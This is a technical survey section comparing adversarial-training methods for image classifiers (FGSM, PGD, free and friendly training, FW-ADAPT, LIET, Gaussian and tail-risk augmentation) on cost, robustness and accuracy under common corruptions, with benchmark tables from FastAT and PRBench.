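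SORA's fixed settings depend partly on the data, because its developers chose two of the three using PathMNIST. With the cap at 2ε, changing those two settings moved accuracy under PGD-10 between 48.2% and 48.9% on CIFAR-10, and between 19.9% and 45.6% on PathMNIST. All three runs with the constant at 0.05 instead of 0.02 did badly on PathMNIST, probably because the step then stays at its cap until the average r falls to 0.2.

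That constant also does not scale with the radius. At 3/255 the step stays at its cap until r falls below 0.15, but at 16/255 it starts shrinking once r falls below 0.84. This may help explain why, on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, SORA had higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM (67.7% against 61.2%) but lower accuracy under PGD-10 (27.1% against 29.2%).

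## What extra ascent steps cost and what they add

Training with k ascent steps takes k + 1 forward-backward passes per batch, one for each ascent step and one for the weight update. PGD-10 therefore takes 11, PGD-7 takes 8 and FGSM takes 2. Training on random noise takes 1, the same as ordinary training, because drawing the noise requires no gradient.

### From passes to minutes

By this count, PGD-10 should take 5.5 times as long as FGSM, but measured times grow more slowly. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, timed 30 epochs of CIFAR-10 training with different numbers of steps.

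| Training | Passes per batch | Passes relative to FGSM | Minutes | Minutes relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 1 | 11.1 | 1 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 1.5 | 15.3 | 1.4 |
| PGD-5 | 6 | 3 | 28.3 | 2.5 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 5.5 | 49.8 | 4.5 |

These times lie almost exactly on the line 6.7 + 4.3k minutes. Each ascent step added 4.3 minutes, and everything else took 6.7, including the pass for the weight update, the update itself, and loading and cropping the images. An ascent step can also take less time than the weight-update pass, because it needs the gradient only with respect to the input and the software can skip the gradients for the weights. If the line extends to k = 0, training on noise would take about 60% as long as FGSM, rather than half.

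*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result on a much wider network. PGD-7 took 5,418 minutes and ordinary training took 780, a ratio of 6.9, which is lower than the 8 expected from the number of passes.

The number of ascent steps is a poor guide to how much time and memory a method needs if it also does other work. GradAlign takes one ascent step, but in the FastAT Benchmark of Pan and Yao it needed 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,996 for plain FGSM, because it differentiates through a gradient. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradient information saved in earlier iterations, and on Tiny-ImageNet it needed 18.6 GB of GPU memory, compared with 4.6 GB for both plain FGSM and PGD training. Extra ascent steps add almost no memory because they run one after another and can reuse the same space.

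### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on fast adversarial training usually test their methods with different networks, schedules and data, so their published figures are hard to compare. For the FastAT Benchmark, published in April 2026, Pan and Yao rewrote more than twenty methods in a single codebase. They used each method to train an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant of that network on Tiny-ImageNet. All runs lasted 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size, and none used extra images. They ran each method three times with different random seeds and kept the checkpoint from each run with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 or 2,000 validation images.

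The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent, followed by training time in seconds, for nine of the methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 / 7,027 | 26.90 / 7,015 | 19.77 / 28,573 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33 / 6,954 | 21.44 / 6,724 | 17.04 / 28,575 |
| LIET | 49.99 / 2,605 | 26.64 / 2,344 | 19.88 / 11,463 |
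| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 / 2,647 | 26.29 / 2,657 | 19.55 / 11,200 |
| NuAT | 50.10 / 2,937 | 14.41 / 3,092 | 10.20 / 15,309 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 / 1,824 | 26.20 / 1,878 | 18.74 / 10,000 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 / 1,941 | 24.86 / 2,063 | 18.79 / 8,163 |
| Free adversarial training | 44.34 / 1,979 | 21.76 / 1,981 | 13.51 / 8,293 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 / 1,996 | 16.62 / 2,072 | 14.87 / 8,109 |

The best one-step methods came within about half a point of PGD training with weight averaging and took well under half the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET scored 0.11 points higher than PGD, but that difference is smaller than the spread between PGD runs.

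Small differences in training time mean little. LIET's time differed by a tenth between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have the same number and size of images. FGSM-RS-CS finished sooner than plain FGSM, although it adds a random start and a constraint on how fast the loss may change during training.

PGD has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, PGD with averaging classified 57.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 50.5% for LIET. The gap was 3.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR-10. FGSM-PGI stayed within about a point of PGD on the two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but it required extra memory.

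### LIET and NuAT

Label information elimination training (LIET) builds on the idea that one-step perturbations contain information about the label. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) tested this idea by assigning each image a random label and computing an FGSM perturbation for that label. It argued that the label information in the perturbation eventually dominates the network's prediction. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025), which introduced LIET, found that after a collapse some of this information also transfers from one image to another.

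LIET computes an FGSM pattern for each class on a plain grey image. Before attacking a training image, it adds or subtracts the pattern for that image's class, with equal probability. It then computes the gradient at the shifted image and applies the resulting FGSM step to the original. The random shift makes the perturbation harder to predict from the label. A second term in the loss penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. Computing the clean outputs may account for some of the extra time LIET takes compared with plain FGSM.

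NuAT also penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs. It had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any one-step method on CIFAR-10, but did worse than plain FGSM on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. On Tiny-ImageNet, its clean accuracy was only 26.6%, and its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of just 0.4 points, so an unsuitable setting seems a likelier cause of the poor results than an unlucky seed. A penalty that works for CIFAR-10's ten classes may be too strong or too weak for Tiny-ImageNet's 200, though Pan and Yao did not test this.

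### Confounding factors in the benchmark

Weight averaging raised PGD's AutoAttack accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. Each gain is much larger than the gap between PGD with averaging and LIET. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, so the PGD row without it is evidently an exception. Most of LIET's gain over that row comes from averaging rather than from a better attack.

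The benchmark's checkpoint selection also affects the results, because the best validation checkpoint can come from before a collapse. Plain FGSM's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low, at 69.2%, which is consistent with such an early checkpoint and close to what Wong and colleagues got with early stopping.

Selection by PGD-10 accuracy can fail when gradients are masked. On CIFAR-10, ELLE averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. If two of its three runs scored about the same, these figures imply about 47% for each and 3% for the third. The same calculation gives the third run about 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under PGD-50, so validation with PGD-10 would have shown little sign of the failure.

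PGD tests overstate the robustness of some one-step methods even when training doesn't collapse. On CIFAR-10, LIET had higher accuracy than PGD training under PGD-50 (56.0% vs. 54.2%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

Pan and Yao also developed two of the tested methods, LIET and FGSM-UAP, with colleagues. They may have known how to configure these two better than the methods they reimplemented from other groups. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023), an earlier comparison of more than ten fast methods, likewise reported that its own method did best. However, the main result of the FastAT Benchmark doesn't depend on LIET, since FGSM-PGI, from a different group, was only 0.1 points behind it on CIFAR-10.

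The paper does not state how many ascent steps its PGD training used. PGD took about 3.5 times as long as plain FGSM. With the overheads Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measured, this ratio would correspond to about seven steps, but ten would fit if the fixed overhead were higher.

More importantly, the benchmark also omits PGD with only two or three steps. If PGD-2 took 1.4 times as long as FGSM here too, it would need about 2,750 seconds on CIFAR-10, close to LIET's 2,605. That would make PGD-2 with weight averaging the natural comparison for LIET.

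### How robustness changes with the number of steps

Experiments by Tsiligkaridis and Roberts fill part of this gap. The experiments fine-tuned networks trained on clean images for a further 30 epochs. The PGD attacks took k steps of 2.5ε/k, so their total reach was 2.5ε for every k. The one-step method used a random start and a step of ε. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent.

| Ascent steps | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 16/255 |
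|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.97 | – | 16.47 | 3.92 |
| 2 | 44.12 | 16.49 | 21.99 | 7.14 |
| 5 | 45.46 | 22.27 | – | 10.88 |
| 10 | 45.38 | 22.62 | 23.10 | 11.30 |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, going from two steps to five added 1.3 points and 13 minutes. Going from five to ten added another 21.5 minutes but no points. At 16/255, going from two to five added 5.8 points, but going from five to ten added very little.

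The large gain from the second step at 8/255 is less certain, because a better one-step baseline would shrink it. Random-start FGSM reached 40.6% under PGD-50 in these runs, while Wong and colleagues got 44.0% with the same step size.

Two-step training may also have performed worse at 16/255 because its steps were 20/255 long, longer than the radius. Part of the gain from five steps could therefore come from using shorter steps. With the reach held fixed, adding steps also shortens them, so the two effects cannot be completely separated.

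Shafahi and colleagues found a much larger difference on CIFAR-100 with a wide residual network. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 17.1% with PGD-2 training to 22.8% with PGD-7 training, while clean accuracy fell from 67.9% to 59.9%. They adapted the training code of Mądry and colleagues, which used ascent steps of 2/255. If they kept that step size, their two-step attack could change a pixel value by only 4/255, half the usual radius. The weaker attack would then explain both the lower robustness and the higher clean accuracy after PGD-2 training.

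### Free adversarial training

Free adversarial training, introduced by Shafahi and colleagues, updates the weights and the perturbation from the same backward pass. It uses each batch m times in a row, as follows:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to the images and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move δ by ε in the direction of the input gradient's sign, and clip it back to the ball.
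4. Repeat until the batch has had m passes, then start the next batch from the final δ.

The method divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, an 80-epoch schedule goes through the data 10 times, with eight passes per image each time.

In this attack, unlike in PGD, the weights change between ascent steps, so each input gradient is computed on the network as it was before the latest weight update. The first perturbation for a new batch comes from different images, so it may be no better than a random start.

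On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 replays took 785 minutes and reached 46.8% accuracy under PGD-20, while PGD-7 training took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.8%. Clean accuracy was 86.0% for free training and 87.3% for PGD-7. Five repeated runs gave very similar results. Free training with m = 2 reached only 33.9% under the same attack, and m = 10 did slightly worse than m = 8. On CIFAR-100, free training with m = 8 beat PGD-7 on both clean accuracy (62.1% against 59.9%) and accuracy under PGD-20 (25.9% against 22.8%).

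Later comparisons were less favourable to free training. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tried several values of m on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With m = 12, free training reached 41.0% under AutoAttack in 27 minutes, while PGD-2 reached 44.1% in 15 minutes. In the FastAT Benchmark, free training took about as long as N-FGSM but was less robust on all three datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was less robust even than plain FGSM.

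Free training's original time saving also depended on a long schedule. It takes barely longer than ordinary training, but the ordinary run took 13 hours. Wong and colleagues pointed out that standard training can finish in minutes on CIFAR-10, and their faster schedule also greatly shortened PGD training. Free training is still used, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which chose it to reduce the computation needed to train its robust models.

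### Friendly adversarial training

PGD training normally takes all k steps even if the first makes the network misclassify the image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed stopping earlier. Their method, friendly adversarial training, checks the prediction before each step and allows only τ more steps once the prediction is wrong.

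Suppose the limit is ten steps, τ is 1, and an image becomes misclassified after three steps. The attack takes a fourth step, then stops if the image is still misclassified. An image that stays correctly classified gets all ten steps. With τ = 0, an image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation gets no ascent steps, and training uses the clean image.

Friendly adversarial training changes the training objective as well as the amount of computation. It looks for a misclassified point whose loss is only slightly above what misclassification requires, and if it can't find one, it uses the point with the highest loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that perturbations far past the decision boundary mix the internal features of different classes, which makes the training examples hard to fit.

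The average number of backward passes per image starts well below the limit and rises during training, because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. The main results are given in passes rather than time, and the reduction in passes probably overstates the time saved. A GPU processes a batch of images together, so stopping the attack on one image saves little time unless the program removes that image from the batch.

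On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, friendly training at 8/255 reached 89.3% accuracy on clean images and 46.1% under PGD-20. Its clean accuracy was about two points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, with similar robustness and fewer passes. With TRADES at its stronger setting, early stopping raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.6 points.

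### Adapting the number of steps with FW-ADAPT

The number of steps can also change between epochs. FW-ADAPT, the method that Tsiligkaridis and Roberts developed, sets it from a measurement of how much the gradient changes during a two-step attack. It replaces PGD with the Frank–Wolfe method, which averages the current perturbation with the corner of the ball that FGSM would choose at that point:

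δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γ · ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)).

The first step uses γ = 1, which gives the plain FGSM perturbation, and later steps use smaller values. No projection is needed, because an average of two points in the ball is also in the ball.

If no entry of the gradient changes sign, the second step leaves the perturbation unchanged. Where a sign flips, the pixel value moves back towards the inside of the ball. With γ = 2/3, for example, it ends ε/3 from its original value, while pixels whose gradient sign doesn't flip stay ε away from theirs. The perturbation therefore gets shorter as more signs flip.

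The measurement divides the Euclidean length of the perturbation by ε√d, its largest possible value for d pixel values. If a share p of the signs flips at the second step, the ratio is

‖δ‖₂ / (ε√d) = √(1 − 4pγ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 2/3, the ratio is 0.95 when 10% of the entries flip and 0.86 when 30% flip. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found that more than 30% of entries always flipped in collapsed networks, while as few as 10% could flip in more robust ones. In one FGSM run, the two-step attack fooled the network on only 16% of images, but the drop in the ratio still revealed the collapse.

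A high ratio also suggests that extra steps are unnecessary, because the gradient barely changes along the attack. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts state this as a theorem that limits how far a many-step perturbation can be from the FGSM one. The constant in their bound is too small for the step weights they use. With γ = 2/3 and 10% flips, the second step moves the perturbation by 42% of the maximum length, but the theorem allows only 30%. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the distance shrinks to zero as the flips disappear.

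At the start of each epoch, FW-ADAPT trains on two-step attacks for a few batches and averages the ratio. If the average is above a chosen threshold, the rest of the epoch uses half as many steps as the previous epoch. Otherwise it uses two more, up to a maximum. An earlier method, from *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, instead stops the attack on each image once the convergence criterion for that image is small enough. SORA always takes a single step and adapts its length.

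At a radius of 8/255, most of the training time that FW-ADAPT saves over PGD-10 comes from using about two steps, and there is little evidence that adapting the number of steps helps. On CIFAR-10, FW-ADAPT with a threshold of 0.900 reached 45.1% accuracy under AutoAttack after 16.9 minutes of training, compared with 45.4% after 49.8 minutes for PGD-10 and 44.1% after 15.3 minutes for PGD-2. On CIFAR-100, PGD-2 was slightly more accurate than FW-ADAPT (22.0% against 21.6%) and took almost the same time.

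Adaptation is easier to justify at 16/255, where two steps are too few. On CIFAR-10, FW-ADAPT reached 29.6% accuracy under PGD-50 after 22.4 minutes of training, compared with 24.8% after 15.2 minutes for PGD-2 and 30.6% after 28.2 minutes for PGD-5. Three or four fixed steps would probably give a result close to FW-ADAPT's, but FW-ADAPT doesn't require a search for the number of steps. However, it does require a threshold, and Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tried 15 of them.

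### When a stronger training attack helps

A training attack can be made stronger by taking more steps within the same radius or by using a larger radius. More steps help when the attack is too weak to find the damaging perturbations. Once it can find them, further steps mostly make training slower and sometimes reduce clean accuracy.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested this by varying τ, which controls how far the attack continues after the first misclassification. Over five runs on each of two networks, robust accuracy rose at small values of τ and then levelled off, while clean accuracy kept falling after τ passed 2. The robustness tests used FGSM, PGD and the C&W attack, which maximises the gap between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score. They did not include AutoAttack, but the AutoAttack results for PGD-5 and PGD-10 at 8/255 show a similar plateau.

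Increasing the radius carries more risk. In the same study, networks given standard PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10 became slightly more robust at 8/255 as the training radius grew, but much less robust once it passed about 0.06, or 15/255. On SVHN the drop came at about half that radius. The limit depends on the training set-up, since the PGD-10 network that Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained at 16/255 still had 22.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius. Its clean accuracy was only 63.2%, compared with 82.3% for the network trained at 8/255. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that clean accuracy falls further as the radius grows.

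Stopping the ascent early makes larger training radii more usable. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues doubled the friendly training radius to 16/255, accuracy at the usual test radius of 8/255 rose from 46.1% to 49.9% under PGD-20. It rose less under the C&W attack, from 46.8% to 48.6%. The same change to the TRADES version added 1.1 points under PGD-20 and only 0.1 under C&W, so part of the apparent benefit is specific to PGD.

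The number of steps needed also depends on the norm. Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training Against ℓ0 Bounded Perturbations*, studied attacks that may change only a limited number of pixels, but by any amount. They found that the loss surface is more uneven than under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norms, which makes catastrophic overfitting worse. Softer labels and a TRADES-like loss prevented this overfitting and narrowed but did not close the gap between one-step and multi-step training.

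## Training on random noise and robustness to most perturbations

Gaussian augmentation adds independent random noise to each pixel value of the training images and keeps their labels. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Most draws are small, but the noise is not confined to a fixed radius. The method needs no ascent steps. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.1 has a Euclidean length of about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5, while ℓ2 attacks are usually limited to a radius of 0.5.

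Probabilistic robustness measures how well a network withstands such noise. For an image x with label y, it is the probability

P[f(x + δ) = y], with δ drawn from a stated distribution,

where f gives the predicted class. Worst-case robustness asks instead whether any allowed δ makes the prediction wrong.

### One error in a million

Suppose a network misclassifies an image under one random perturbation in a million. Its probabilistic robustness on that image is 99.9999%, but its worst-case robustness is zero, because a single adversarial example is enough to make it zero. A tester who tries a thousand random perturbations has a 99.9% chance of seeing no error, and would need about 690,000 for an even chance of finding one. An attacker who follows the gradient may find one in a few steps.

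Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how close such an error would be. If a linear model has an error rate μ under Gaussian noise around an image, the nearest error lies at the Euclidean distance

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard normal curve with probability μ below it. For one in a million, that point is −4.75. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore at a distance of 0.475, just inside the usual attack radius, although a typical noisy image is 5.5 away. An error rate of 1% would put the nearest error at 0.23.

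Deep networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that produces a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both increased the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, with augmentation having more effect on the noise level and adversarial training on the distance.

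For any classifier that misclassifies a fraction μ of an image's copies with added Gaussian noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This bound applies only to the noisy copies, so the clean image could be much further from an error.

The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception to the general pattern. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The thresholding in its first layer works well against changes of up to 0.3, but Gaussian noise of this strength changes nearly a third of pixel values by more than that, which probably explains its lower accuracy.

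### The case for average-case training

Many classifiers never face an attacker. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) argues that probabilistic robustness is more relevant to most real applications than worst-case robustness, because it measures how often ordinary disturbances cause errors. This is reasonable for a camera that sorts fruit, but it supports training on the disturbances the camera will meet, and independent pixel noise is only one of them. Dirt on the lens or a change in the light affects many pixels together. When there is an attacker, they choose the disturbance, so average performance under random disturbances is a poor guide to performance under attack. Square Attack shows that the attacker doesn't need gradients to do this.

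Supporters of average-case training also point out that worst-case training lowers clean accuracy. In PRBench, an 18-layer residual network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images had a clean accuracy of 94.9%. Training on uniform noise lowered this to 94.2%, while PGD training lowered it to 83.8%. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for the difference, using a linear classifier that separates two normally distributed classes in d dimensions. If the classifier may fail on any fixed share of perturbations, however small, the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If it must withstand every perturbation, the extra error does not vanish as d grows. This is because, as in the earlier linear example, random changes mostly cancel while worst-case changes add up.

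Losing eleven points of clean accuracy is a serious drawback when there is no attacker. Much of that loss comes from the radius of 8/255, though, and worst-case training at a smaller radius can reduce clean accuracy by less than two points. High clean accuracy is of little use when there is an attacker, since AutoAttack reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 0.0%.

Finally, rare failures may be tolerable, depending on how often the system runs and how much harm an error does. A camera that processes 30 frames a second and fails on one frame in a million makes an error about every nine hours. Such an error hardly matters in a photo album, and a system that compares successive frames could often correct it, but it might be unacceptable in a vehicle's braking system. An attacker can also make failures frequent by reusing a perturbation that works.

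Even without an attacker, someone has to show that failures are rare enough. Robey and colleagues measured average accuracy under noise with 100 random draws per test image. If none of the 100 draws produces an error, the true error rate for that image could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million error-free draws per image.

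### Noise and adversarial training on common corruptions

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built two datasets, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, to test classifiers on image damage that no attacker chose. For each dataset, they applied 15 main corruptions to the ordinary test images at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression and reduced contrast.

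Two studies of CIFAR-10-C seem to disagree. Ford and colleagues found Gaussian augmentation slightly better overall than adversarial training, while Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found adversarial training better. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with each group's average calculated from the published results for individual corruptions.

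| Study | Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | clean images | 58.5 | 74.6 | 89.2 | 82.1 | 76.3 |
| Ford | adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 77.8 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Ford | Gaussian, σ up to 0.1 | 88.1 | 76.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 81.2 |
| Kireev | clean images | 52.9 | 74.8 | 86.3 | 79.2 | 74.6 |
| Kireev | adversarial, ℓ2 radius 0.1 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
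| Kireev | Gaussian on every image, σ = 0.05 | 84.6 | 75.7 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| Kireev | Gaussian on half of each batch, σ = 0.1 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 82.5 | 85.0 |

The groups differ slightly between the studies. Ford and colleagues left out Gaussian noise and frost, and included speckle noise and Gaussian blur.

Most of the disagreement disappears without the noise corruptions, which closely resemble the noise used in training. On the other 12 corruptions, Ford and colleagues report 81.8% accuracy for adversarial training and 79.4% for Gaussian augmentation. Kireev and colleagues report 83.8% for adversarial training, 79.4% for noise on every image, and 83.9% for noise on half of each batch. The half-noise method's 1.6-point overall lead over adversarial training therefore comes almost entirely from corruptions similar to its training data.

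The remaining differences come from the training settings. Ford and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with a radius of 8/255, far too large for robustness to corruptions. When Kireev and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ radius, accuracy on the corruptions was 82.7% at 1/255 but only 73.8% at 8/255, slightly below ordinary training. Under the ℓ2 norm, accuracy rose from 78.2% at a radius of 0.01 to 83.4% at 0.1, then fell to 79.4% at 0.5, the radius used in most work on ℓ2 attacks. Kireev and colleagues chose the radius using the test corruptions, which could have favoured their method, but using four extra corruptions instead led to the same choice on CIFAR-10.

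A single ascent step is enough at these small radii, so adversarial training took 1.3 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.6%.

Training within a radius of 0.1 helps against corruptions that are often 20 to 100 times as long. The linear formula suggests why, at least for noise. If the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1, the error rate is 1% for noise with σ = 0.043, even though that noise has a typical length of 2.4 on a CIFAR-10 image. The formula doesn't cover blur and fog, because they are not random directions.

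### Overfitting to one noise level

The two studies also added noise differently. Ford and colleagues drew a new σ for each image, uniformly between zero and the maximum. Kireev and colleagues used a fixed σ, and found that a network trained with σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss when the test noise was nearly that strong and a higher loss on images with less noise. They called this σ-overfitting.

The cause is probably the nearly constant length of high-dimensional noise. With σ = 0.05, almost every training image lies at a distance of about 2.8 from its original, so the network is rarely trained on cleaner ones. Leaving half of each batch clean fixes most of the problem on CIFAR-10. It raised accuracy on the corruptions from 80.5% to 85.0%, with the best σ chosen separately for each scheme, and clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. Ford and colleagues varied σ, which has a similar effect because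 many images then receive only weak noise.

Adversarial training did not overfit to its radius. Its one-step perturbations also have a fixed length, so constant length alone can't explain σ-overfitting. Kireev and colleagues suggest that the size of the noise matters, since their adversarial perturbations had a length of only 0.1. They also think σ-overfitting resembles catastrophic overfitting, because in both cases the network fits the particular perturbations used in training.

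### Fog, contrast and larger images

Both kinds of training do badly on fog and reduced contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, Ford and colleagues measured 85.7% accuracy for the ordinary network, 55.3% for the adversarially trained one and 19.4% for the one trained on noise with σ up to 0.1. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered average accuracy on contrast from 76.4% to 72.3% even at the smallest ℓ2 radius they tried. Both corruptions shrink the differences between pixel values, and a network that has learned to ignore small differences may not detect enough of them to classify the image.

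On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, adversarial training barely improved accuracy on the corruptions, from 47.5% with ordinary training to 48.4% at best. Adding noise to half of each batch raised it to 55.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 83.8%. Adding noise to every image did slightly worse than training without noise.

Gains from noise training can also be fragile. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images with added noise (σ up to 0.4). This raised its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when they added the noise directly to the test images. On the published ImageNet-C files, which store the noisy images with JPEG compression, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the highest severity, compression reduced accuracy from 57% to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference.

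Augmentation designed for image corruptions does better than either method, though adding adversarial training to it can improve results further. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of an image, reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, or 88.6% with a penalty for inconsistent predictions. Kireev and colleagues raised this to 89.6% by adding a form of adversarial training that perturbs several of the network's internal layers as well as the image.

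Small differences between studies call for some caution. Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, reports a 2.7-point gain on CIFAR-10-C from a new training recipe that changes the loss function, learning-rate schedule and ordinary image augmentation. That gain is about as large as the gap between adversarial training and training with noise on every image.

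### Training on the worst random draws

Gaussian augmentation averages the loss over all random perturbations, so a few very damaging ones barely affect it. The tail-risk objective of Robey and colleagues gives these more influence by averaging, for each image, over only the fraction ρ of random perturbations with the highest loss. In finance, this quantity is called conditional value at risk.

Suppose ten random perturbations of an image produce eight losses of 0.1, one of 1 and one of 3. With ρ = 1, the objective is the mean of all ten losses, 0.48. With ρ = 0.2, it is the mean of the two largest, 2, and with ρ = 0.1, it is the single largest, 3. So lowering ρ moves the objective from the average case towards the worst case.

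Training does not need to sort the losses. The tail average equals the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + (1/ρ) · E[max(L(θ, x + δ, y) − t, 0)].

For each image, the method draws a set of perturbations and adjusts the threshold t until about a fraction ρ of them have losses above t. It then updates the weights using only the perturbations above the threshold. In the example with ρ = 0.2, any threshold between 0.1 and 1 gives the correct value of 2.

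Robey and colleagues originally had a more lenient aim, which was a low loss on all but a share ρ of perturbations, with no limit on the loss for the rest. In the example with ρ = 0.2, this requirement depends only on the loss of 0.1, not on the losses of 1 and 3. It is hard to optimise directly, so they minimise the tail average, which is never smaller than the loss the requirement depends on. This trains the network hardest on the perturbations it could get wrong under the original aim.

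In theory the method approaches the true maximum, but in practice it can do no better than the worst perturbation it draws. In the earlier linear example, the worst-case perturbation shifts the score by 1.93, while the largest shift among a million random draws would typically be about 0.17. Training with a low ρ and a limited number of draws is therefore still very far from PGD training.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this analysis. The last column of the table gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of uniform random perturbations within 8/255. All values are percentages.

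| Training | Clean | PGD attack | Right on 99% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.4 | 1.3 | 79.2 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 1.1 | 79.2 |
| PGD | 84.4 | 47.1 | 82.3 |
| Tail risk | 93.8 | 0.7 | 88.6 |

Tail-risk training had the highest accuracy under random perturbations and kept nearly all the clean accuracy, but it gave no protection against PGD attacks. On SVHN, its accuracy under random perturbations was 91.7%, compared with 83.8% for PGD training. On MNIST, the two methods were almost equal, at 98.5% and 98.3%. Lowering ρ improved accuracy under attack but reduced clean accuracy.

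### PRBench

PRBench compares 13 training methods on probabilistic robustness, using 229 trained models, seven datasets and ten network architectures. Adversarial training usually improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, while training on noise kept more clean accuracy but gave almost no worst-case robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cautiously hypothesize that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at probabilistic robustness.

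This conclusion depends on which images the score includes. PRBench calculates probabilistic robustness only over images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so low clean accuracy does not lower the score. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all noisy test images that the network classifies correctly.

The next table shows both versions for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with the published score first and the multiplied score second. The column headings 0.03, 0.08 and 0.12 are the radii of the uniform test noise. For comparison, 8/255 is about 0.031. All scores are in per cent.

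| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 / 92.6 | 76.2 / 72.3 | 47.1 / 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 / 93.3 | 90.9 / 85.6 | 70.5 / 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3 | – | 99.4 / 92.8 | 96.2 / 89.8 | 85.3 / 79.6 |
| Tail risk | 89.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 / 88.7 | 87.8 / 78.9 | 68.3 / 61.4 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 / 83.5 | 97.9 / 82.1 | 94.9 / 79.5 |
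| KL-PGD | 87.6 | 44.8 | 99.6 / 87.2 | 97.9 / 85.7 | 94.7 / 82.9 |
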